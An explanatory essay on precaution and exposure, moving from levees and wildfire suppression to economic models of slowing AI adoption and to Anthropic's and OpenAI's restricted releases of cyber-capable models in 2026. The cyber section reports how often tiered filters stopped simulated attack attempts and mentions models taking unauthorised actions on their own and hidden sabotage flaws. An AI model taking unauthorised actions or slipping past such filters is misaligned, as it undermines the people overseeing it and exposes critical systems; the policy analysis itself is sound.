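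Mapping a flood zone also gives people a reason to build just outside it. ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes how development clusters along the boundary, where houses are exempt from the flood-zone rules and still have a view of the river, even though floodwater can cross the line. Even so, the United States has built less on floodplains than its reputation suggests. Grist reported on a national survey which found that, between 2001 and 2019, the country built fewer structures there than it would have if cities had grown at random. The survey covers floodplains in general, so it is only indirect evidence about land behind levees.

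The rules are weaker behind many levees. When federal officials accredit a levee as strong enough, they redraw the flood map, which makes insurance cheaper and relaxes the obligation to buy it. Land removed from the flood zone is also exempt from the zone's requirement to elevate new houses. Accreditation therefore removes some of the best defences against a levee failure. Only about 17% of levees are accredited, and Vinnakota and Ziff found that accreditation caused no further drop in insurance uptake, perhaps because lower prices attracted about as many buyers as were lost when the obligation was relaxed. Since 2021 the programme's prices have better reflected the risk that remains behind levees. This should discourage some building without a ban, although it makes living there more expensive.

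The effect of levees also depends on whether the government can make binding promises. Ouazad and Kahn begin with an observation by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott that people will build on a floodplain if they expect the government to protect them once they are there. The government could keep them away by refusing to build the levee, but only if they believed it. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a planner who can make binding promises builds some levees and then lets them gradually wear out. A planner who can't make such promises keeps building, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. Letting a levee decay is risky, because in the model even a single investment that wears out completely can affect where people live for more than five decades.

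### Putting out the mild fires

Firefighters face a similar problem in forests. According to *The fire suppression bias*, an article by the forest researcher Mark Kreider, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres (121 hectares), and the 1% that escape account for 98% of the burned area. Crews can usually put out a low fire on a cool, still day, but they can do very little about a fire in the treetops in a hot wind.

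Putting out mild fires raises the average severity of the remaining fires in two ways. First, dead wood that would have burned stays on the ground, so the same spark on the same day would start a hotter fire. Second, removing mild fires leaves a larger share of severe ones, which would raise the average even if the fuel never changed. Kreider calls this selection effect the suppression bias.

The two are hard to separate in real forests because hardly any land has gone without suppression. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) therefore used a simulation in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They generated thousands of ignitions, each with its own date and weather, and ran every one under several policies. With no suppression, a fire burned until the weather stopped it. Under maximum suppression, crews arrived within an hour. Their chance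 of containing the fire depended on its size and intensity, and above a certain intensity they could do almost nothing. Under "progressive" suppression, crews left low-intensity fire mostly alone and concentrated on more intense fire, up to the intensity at which suppression became impossible.

Kreider and colleagues scored severity from 0 (unburned) to 3, based on how much vegetation the fire kills and how much soil organic matter it consumes. They repeated the runs over a range of drier climates and a range of heavier fuel loads, with each range representing 240 years of change.

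| Policy | Change in average severity (drier climate / more fuel) | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | – | 39 | 94 |
| Maximum suppression | +0.21 / +0.22 | 14 | 19 |
| Progressive suppression | −0.04 / −0.03 | 44 | 133 |

Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. The whole increase was due to selection, because every policy faced the same weather and fuel, and fires in earlier years had no effect on later ones. Suppression did not make any flames burn hotter, though the paper's title is easy to misread as a claim that it did.

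### How much is fuel and how much is selection

In the simulation, it would take 102 years of fuel build-up without suppression to raise average severity as much as maximum suppression does immediately through selection. Kreider and colleagues based their rate of build-up on the difference between modelled forests with and without suppression, so the fuel and selection effects both result from the same policy. If the fuel effect grows steadily and the two effects add together, then after 50 years of maximum suppression about a third of the rise in average severity comes from fuel and two thirds from selection, and after a century they contribute about equally.

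NRFSN (2026), in a research brief for land managers, concludes that suppression may raise average severity more than fuel accumulation does. On these figures, that holds for roughly the first hundred years. But only fuel accumulation affects whether suppression has made a particular fire worse, and its share of the increase in average severity grows every year.

The split between the effects of fuel build-up and selection is rough. The rate of build-up comes from modelled dead wood over just 30 years, from 1980 to 2010, and the simulation spreads fuel evenly across a uniform slope. Some forests gain fuel much faster than others. Kreider and colleagues think they may have understated the total effect of suppression, because they never simulated the extra fuel and the selection together.

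The doubling times can also mislead, because maximum suppression still reduces the total area burned. The area grows faster in percentage terms because it starts so low. If a drier climate raised the burned area from 1,000 to 2,000 hectares without suppression, and from 50 to 400 hectares with it, the area would grow faster under suppression but still end up only a fifth as large.

In an earlier simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013), strong active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89%, while a more opportunistic strategy cut it by about 10%. If the burned area falls by 89% and the share that burns severely doubles, the severely burned area still falls by 78%. That figure is only an illustration because the two simulations differ so much, but the severe share would have to grow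 about ninefold before firefighting on that scale increased the severely burned area.

In this arithmetic, preventing a mild event always avoids a loss, which is reasonable for small floods but often wrong for forest fires. A low-intensity fire clears dead wood and leaves most large trees alive, and some plants and animals depend on it. In the decision rule, such a fire has a negative loss, so preventing it does harm. But the same fire at the edge of a town may be worth putting out at almost any expense.

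### Letting some fires burn

Land managers can undo some of the damage by letting fires burn in moderate weather or by setting them under planned conditions, which is called prescribed burning. Many Indigenous peoples also have long traditions of cultural burning. According to NRFSN's brief, prescribed burning, cultural burning and managed wildfires can reverse the effects of suppression.

A larger number of mild fires lowers average wildfire severity in two ways. The mild fires lower the average immediately because they are counted in it, but this does not help a town in the path of a severe fire. They also use up fuel, which makes a later fire on the same ground less severe. Kreider's simulation captures only the immediate effect, so its result for progressive suppression (about 15% less of each fire burning at high severity) provides little evidence about the benefit of reduced fuel. Models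 and small field experiments support that benefit, but there is much less evidence from large wildfires in real landscapes.

Kreider and colleagues expect the more frequent burning under progressive suppression to produce more frequent low-level smoke, even if it reduces the heavy smoke from large fires. They suggest subsidised air filters and public clean-air rooms. Letting a fire spread is not always safe, and many people expect crews to put out every one. Opportunities to let fires spread also become rarer as the climate dries and more houses are built among the trees. Kreider and colleagues therefore suggest full suppression near buildings and more tolerance of fire where less is at risk.

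## Slowing the adoption of AI across the economy

Limiting the spread of AI is much like limiting construction in a floodplain. The limit may not change the chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, but it reduces the number of firms, schools and public services that depend on AI if that happens. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends largely on how easily users could go back to their old methods, and on whether anyone can discover the dangers without widespread use.

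### Forty users or ten

Suppose forty units of activity, such as hospital groups or payments networks, use AI. (The numbers here are invented.) A disaster then shows that AI does harm in all of them. Half can switch back at once and lose nothing. The other twenty cannot, and each loses 2, for a total loss of 40. If a limit on adoption had kept the number using AI to ten, five would be unable to switch back and the total loss would be 10. The disaster is equally likely in both cases, so the limit's whole benefit comes from making the disaster less severe.

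If each of the thirty units held back forgoes a benefit of 0.3 in a year, the limit costs 9. It saves 30 if the disaster happens, so it pays only if the chance of disaster that year exceeds 30%. The number of units held back doesn't affect this threshold, because the cost and the saving both grow in proportion to it. What matters is how many could have switched back:

| Share that can switch back | Loss with 40 units | Loss with 10 units | Chance of disaster at which the limit breaks even |
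|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2 | None (even a certain disaster is not enough) |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 30% |
| 10% | 72 | 18 | 17% |

A 30% chance of disaster in a single year is a high threshold, but it is based on a stuck unit losing 2 only once. If the unit lost 2 every year for ten years, the limit would save 300 instead of 30 (ignoring discounting), and a 3% chance would be enough.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

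The best-known economic model of this choice, from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), divides the economy into many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at an unknown date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology does damage each year. Some sectors can return to the old technology immediately, and the model assumes that the rest never can.

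| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth in each quality | 2% for the old, 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
| α | How well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
| δ | A sector's yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q_N | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
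| μ | Current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous | 5%, an average wait of 20 years |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 4% |

A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one. The hazard rate, the chance per year that the disaster happens now if it hasn't already, is μλ, which starts at 1%. Adoption affects neither μ nor λ, so keeping sectors off the new technology leaves the chance of disaster unchanged and reduces only exposure, as in the forty-unit example.

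Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, so society's estimate μ falls from 20% to 13% after ten such years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

A risk-neutral planner who weighs output against damage should move a sector to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now, and the right side is the expected cost of being unable to stop using it. The two fractions turn streams that grow forever into lump sums.

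Suppose a sector would do damage equal to three times its output, and it uses the version of the technology that grows by 2.6% a year. If the sector gets stuck, it can no longer return to its old output, which at the start is worth 50 years of current output (1 divided by 0.02). Each year its damage also exceeds its output by twice that output, which is worth another 143 years (2 divided by 0.014). With a 1% hazard rate and a 50% chance of being stuck, the expected loss from using the technology is about 96% of the sector's output. The new technology adds no output at that point because the two technologies are equally good. After twenty years, the gain is 11% of the new technology's output and the expected loss has fallen to 39%. The gain equals the expected loss after about 35 years.

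If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and so would the right side. All sectors should then adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one, however likely a disaster was, because they could all stop using it on the day the disaster happened.

### How slow is slow enough

Sectors that would do the least damage should go first. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives these shares of the economy on the new technology, as long as no disaster has happened:

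| Years | Estimated chance that the technology is dangerous | Adoption if it grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up as the estimated danger shrinks, since halving the danger roughly doubles the excess damage that the planner is willing to risk.

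With the slower-growing technology, no sector should adopt for the first 18 years. If the technology is dangerous, there is a 59% chance that the disaster happens during those years, when nobody is using it. If every sector had adopted immediately, the same disaster on the same date would leave half the economy stuck with the technology. Delaying adoption is therefore an unusually clear example of a precaution that reduces the loss from a disaster without changing its probability.

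The decades in the table are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10%, to allow for lesser dangers. They simply assumed the range of damages and the 50% chance of being stuck. They took the growth rates from a forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. But the model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the 4% discount rate, which excludes any boost of 2 points or more, just over half the forecast range.

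The planner is also risk-neutral. Limiting adoption is a form of self-insurance, so a risk-averse society would normally want more of it.

### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

According to the model, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, even though it offers more. In the last two columns of the table, the faster-improving version gets its first users after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the other, but falls behind after about 22 years.

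Part of the reason is that damage grows with the technology's quality, so a sector stuck with a better AI suffers more harm, and the harm keeps growing. For the sector in the example above, the excess damage is worth 143 years of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and 1,000 years if it grows by 3.8%. The other part is that when growth is close to the discount rate, nearly all of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay hardly reduces it. As the growth rate approaches 4%, adoption almost stops.

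This result holds only if damage is proportional to productivity. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the example with damage that stays fixed as the technology improves. A higher growth rate then leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much faster overall. They think proportional damage is the more natural assumption for AI because, for example, disinformation does more harm when the AI writes better.

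The damage must also exceed the output that comes with it. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage, faster growth again justifies faster adoption. Gradual adoption can still be best there, because waiting keeps society from getting stuck while it learns. If the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large justifies a longer wait.

The surprising result depends just as much on the assumption that stuck sectors can never abandon a harmful technology. If they could do so after ten years, and every other number stayed the same, full adoption would take about 18 years for the slower-growing technology and 10 for the faster-growing one. The paradox would disappear, along with most of the delay. The time it takes to replace a harmful system therefore matters at least as much as how many users can drop it at once.

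Limiting adoption helps only if damage is also proportional to use, which is a separate assumption. It probably holds roughly for lost jobs and failures of AI-run services, since more use means more people affected. But a virus that one person designs with AI could kill as many people in an economy with ten AI users as in one with forty, so limits on particular users suit that danger better than a limit on the whole economy. Damage may also grow faster than use if many stuck units share one supplier and fail together, because each may lose more than it would alone. A limit on their number would then help more than the forty-unit example implies.

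### Why firms adopt too quickly

A firm makes the same calculation as the planner but counts only the damage it bears itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the damage to society, so a sector with damage of 4 acts as if the damage were 2. With the slower-growing technology, that sector adopts after about 29 years, when about 40 would be best, and the whole economy finishes adopting after about 31 years instead of 43. With the faster-growing technology, the economy finishes after about 40 years instead of 59.

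Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, in which case one of the most harmful uses would come early.

A tax on each sector's use of the technology could correct both problems if it equalled the expected damage that the sector ignores. For the sector with damage of 4, this tax would start at 71% of the sector's output with the slower-growing technology. With the faster-growing one, it would start at five times the sector's output, which is effectively a ban. Either tax would eventually fall to zero, because the estimated danger shrinks faster than the damage grows.

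Setting a different tax for every sector takes more information than governments usually have. A single tax would slow adoption everywhere but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, since the firms that bear the least damage themselves would still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others choose freely. They compare this to the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

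### Harms that people discover only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society would learn just as fast if nobody used the new technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for most of the harms people worry about. Economic Policy's summary of the argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, says a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2025 interview, saying the only way to address the risks was to "ship product and learn".

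*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model. Each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit and, if AI is harmful, a larger amount of damage. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts AI, so full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful. The expected damage is 1.05, which exceeds the benefit, so nobody should adopt AI if they could learn nothing from doing so. But if everyone adopts it for one period, the expected loss in that period is only 0.05, and society then knows whether to continue. There is a 65% chance that AI is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, and if it is harmful everyone can stop. Adopting AI for one period is therefore worth 0.60 on average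 (0.65 minus 0.05).

That works only if everyone can stop. The table shows what share of the economy should ideally adopt AI in the first period, ignoring discounting and assuming that a lab would find any harm half the time.

| How society learns | Can users switch back? | Best adoption with a 30% chance of harm | Best adoption with a 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
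| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 58% | 46% |
| In a lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a lab | No | 0% | 0% |

(Gans's draft appears to contain algebra slips in two of its solutions, so these figures come directly from the payoffs it assumes. The pattern agrees with his conclusions.)

If people learn whether AI is harmful by using it and can't switch back, roughly half the economy should adopt it. More adoption makes society more likely to discover any harm, but leaves fewer people who can still avoid it. Optimists should therefore adopt less than they would without learning, and pessimists should adopt more. Gans's argument supports a partial limit when adoption is permanent, so it doesn't always favour speed.

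Gans's model also deals with a different kind of harm from Acemoglu and Lensman's. In Gans's model, a harmful AI does damage from the first day, whether or not anyone has noticed, as leaded petrol did for decades, so finding the harm early reduces the total. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nothing goes wrong until the disaster arrives, so wider use exposes more sectors to it without uncovering anything sooner. Sabotage of AI systems through a hidden flaw would be closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, especially if specialists could look for the flaw before the systems were in wide use.

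Testing a product in the lab works best when the product behaves the same way there as it does in the world. Governments already rely on lab testing for medicines and building materials. Lab testing works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. AI might discourage students by making their work hard to assess, or help them by giving each one a personal tutor. A short trial might show the first effect but not the second. A new social media algorithm could look harmless for a few weeks but change how people behave over several years.

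Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that early use in a few sectors might teach society something and might also raise the risk. If use does raise the risk, slowing adoption would reduce both the chance of a disaster and the loss from it, and their model would understate the value of delay.

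### Learning from a few users

A small trial may provide most of the knowledge that wide adoption would, with much less exposure to harm. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers small experiments to a pause because they let people find harms while there is still time to limit them.

A central question in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is how much a small trial reveals. In its model, the chance of learning rises with the number of users, but less than proportionally. Suppose only release to the whole population would reveal the harm with certainty. In Gans's model, a trial with 1% of the population would have a 1% chance of revealing it. If the chance instead grows with the square root of the number of users, the same trial has a 10% chance. If it grows with the tenth root, the chance is 63%, and there is little reason to expose everyone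 else.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow a full release or require a trial with limited users, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. A tax on expected harm would not work in their model, because developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't tell how optimistic each one is. More than 50 financial regulators already run such trials for new products. Guerreiro and colleagues also count Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example from AI.

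A trial can still mislead. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harms to differ between the short run and the long run, so a reassuring first year does not rule out later harm. Some harms also appear only when adoption is widespread. If one firm in a hundred replaces its junior staff with AI, the workers it dismisses can look for jobs at the other ninety-nine. Even a careful trial of this kind would not reveal the mass unemployment that widespread adoption could cause.

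### How easily users could go back

Acemoglu and Lensman's 50% chance of being stuck is an assumption, and they acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their model. In the past, societies have been stuck with some harmful technologies but not others. Gans (2024, revised 2025) notes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that governments managed to replace ozone-damaging refrigerants and the lead in petrol, although the substitutes cost more at the time.

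Replacing petrol cars has taken much longer. Electric cars competed with them at the start of the twentieth century, and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. In nuclear power, light-water reactors similarly became dominant over heavy-water designs, which were probably safer, because the navy had developed light-water reactors for submarines. By the time the accident at Three Mile Island turned opinion against the existing reactors, the alternatives were far less developed.

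In these cases users were stuck because the alternative had stopped improving. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, the old technology keeps improving by 2% a year even in sectors that abandoned it long ago, and a sector that can return to it does so instantly and at no cost. A real firm that had used AI for ten years might find that the people who knew the old procedures had retired without training replacements. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent research on AI weakening the formation of cognitive skills, which would make going back harder the longer people relied on AI. The chance of being stuck would then rise with time, and a limit on adoption would have to start early to help much.

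Firms may also begin to bear more of the cost of AI-related harm themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports from 2025 that major insurers were trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. A firm without that cover has more reason to make sure it can stop using AI, but only to avoid harm that a court would make it pay for, and only up to the point where it goes bankrupt.

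Governments can make switching back easier by paying for research on alternatives that the market neglects, as Gans suggests. He also describes the opposite strategy of putting more resources into the leading technology until its benefits outweigh its harms. That could work for moderate harms, but it would deepen dependence on the technology and be a poor choice if the harm grew as the technology improved.

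Gans's other suggestions would reduce the damage directly. For example, a public library of documents and recordings with tamper-proof time stamps would help people recognise later forgeries of the historical record. If people learn about AI's harms by using it, such measures also weaken the case for rapid adoption as an experiment, because discovering the damage early would prevent less of it.

A firm can also keep its own fallback, such as staff who still practise the manual procedure. Suppose this costs 0.1 a year for each of the forty units in the first example and raises the share that can switch back from 50% to 90%. The fallback then costs 4 in total and lowers the loss from 40 to 8, so it is worth its cost if the chance of disaster that year exceeds 12.5%. The limit on adoption cost 9 and was worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 30%. Once the fallback is in place, holding back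 thirty units would reduce the loss by only 6, so the limit would not be worth its cost even if disaster were certain.

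## Limiting who can use AI models with strong cyber capabilities

If a single malicious user could cause the harm, that is a reason to limit who can use a particular model and what they can do with it, rather than how much AI the whole economy uses. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both set such limits on models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These limits lower the chance of misuse, and they also give the people who maintain important software some time to repair it before attackers have an equally good model.

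### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a system, steal from it or take control of it. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

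Eleven other organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws and to test their defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

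On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The US government then suspended all access to a newer version, Mythos 5, through an export control directive. On 27 June, Moon reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) that Anthropic was restoring access for selected organisations.

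In October Anthropic merged the programme into a broader one with three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes:

| Access | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Anyone | Code review, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
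| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems, bank transfer networks and the like |

Anthropic tested the tiers with another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary user, its filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, about the same share as with no safeguards. Approved American government security teams could also use Mythos 5.2 by 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026).

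### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but held back some of its capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's internal safety policy. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human help.

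The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it within days. The released model helps with defensive work such as secure code review, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* notes that OpenAI blocks it from creating exploits.

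Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI said it would widen access through Daybreak once it was confident that the model could help defenders with less risk of misuse. Some of Astra's other safeguards are meant to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. Limiting who can use the model does much less to reduce that danger, because it could also take such actions when a vetted user is running it.

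### Fewer attackers and fewer flaws

Having fewer users lowers the probability that one of them misuses the model or lets somebody else in, but this benefit shrinks as a programme grows. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance a year of letting the wrong people use the model (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. A company that wants to admit thousands of defenders therefore has to rely less on choosing them carefully and more on blocking dangerous uses, as Anthropic's lower tiers do.

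The severity effect comes from repairs. Suppose a criminal group gets hold of a model as capable as Mythos Preview and sets out to break into as many systems as it can. If defenders have spent months fixing flaws with a similar model, the same group with the same model gets into fewer systems and does less harm. (If the event were a single break-in, the repairs would count as prevention.)

Withholding the model from everyone would have prevented misuse at least as well, but it would have given defenders no head start. How much limiting access reduces the severity of a catastrophe depends on how long defenders can use such a model before attackers do.

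Vetting probably also creates a selection effect, because it stops ordinary criminals more reliably than it stops a government that can build or steal its own model. The attacks that still happen may therefore be worse on average.

### How long the head start lasts

Attackers who can't access a restricted model can wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is published, and users can remove its safeguards. The head start from restricting access therefore ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches the restricted model's cyber capabilities.

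In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months before. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The overall gap of 4 to 7 months was narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

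A head start of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would end between early August and early November 2026. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so they had a little longer. The organisations that joined in June had about two to five months, and anyone who applied to the new tiers in October had a month at most. Each more capable model gives its early users a new head start, but only on the flaws that earlier models couldn't find.

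These dates could be well off. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps it had seen. A larger jump may take longer to copy. In a later test by the British and American institutes, reported by The Decoder, the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American models. Some of those models may have been newer than Mythos Preview, so the gap is only weak evidence that the head start was longer than four months.

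Other closed models could also end defenders' head start early. AISI lists both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, among the largest jumps in capability. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore short or nonexistent, and defenders kept their head start partly because OpenAI also restricted its cyber models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

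### How much harm the head start prevents

Suppose owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. The share still vulnerable after t months is 0.5^(t/3), or about 40% after four months and 20% after seven. If the loss from an attack is proportional to the number of vulnerable systems, an attack that would have caused a loss of 1,000 on the first day would cause a loss of about 400 after four months and 200 after seven.

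Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general release carries a 10% chance of such an attack, while a restricted one carries a 6% chance and a four-month head start. Under the decision rule, the restriction is worth 40 for the lower probability and another 36 for the reduction in loss (6% of 600). If leaks and rival models kept the chance at 10%, the reduction in loss alone would still be worth 60 (10% of 600).

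The pace of repair matters as much as the length of the head start. Somebody has to find each flaw, check it and write a patch (a corrected version of the software) before users can install anything:

| Wait before a patch is ready | Time for users to install half | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 63% | 31% |
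| None | 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 100% | 50% |

A general release might speed up repairs, because every defender could use the model. Suppose owners then repaired half of the remaining systems every two months instead of every three. Six months after the general release, 13% of systems would still be vulnerable. With a restricted release and a four-month head start, 10% would still be vulnerable six months after attackers caught up. The head start is therefore most valuable against attackers who strike early.

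The assumption that loss is proportional to the number of unrepaired systems is doubtful, because the organisations that repair slowly may be the ones where an attack does the most harm, such as hospitals with old equipment. If the slowest fifth of systems accounted for half of the potential loss, seven months of repairs would cut the loss by 50% instead of 80%.

It also matters whether we count flaws or systems. Suppose each flaw has a 20% chance of remaining, independently of the others. If a system starts with five flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in, there is a 67% chance that at least one remains. Some attacks, however, link several minor flaws together. If an attack needs three particular flaws, there is less than a 1% chance that all three remain.

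### What defenders have found and repaired

The partners found far more flaws than they could quickly repair. They reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical in severity. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners' figure comes from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

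The numbers for patches are much smaller. The table combines Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in this case the programme's May update, with Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* and the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks open-source flaws:

| Flaws | Number | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
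| All open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Flaws that partners and Anthropic had found by October | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 | 7% |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a lower count from Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he found only 217 entries marked as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had counted 2,096 other flaws in September that maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) already knew about. Even if all 15 fixes came from that group, less than 1% of it was repaired in two months, compared with 37% at the pace in the example.

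Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models have found. This comparison is too harsh, because nobody has checked most of them and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure. It is about 4% by Garrity's count and 12% by Anthropic's, which includes every fix the company knows of.

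In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication. That explanation was weaker by November, when Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reported that some serious flaws had passed the deadline and were still unpublished. But the November total includes many recent reports, so the final share of patched flaws should be higher than 12%.

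The other explanation is a shortage of people to check and patch flaws. Outside firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and this is slow. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

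Companies that own their code can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model, which suggests some repair work doesn't depend on restricted access.

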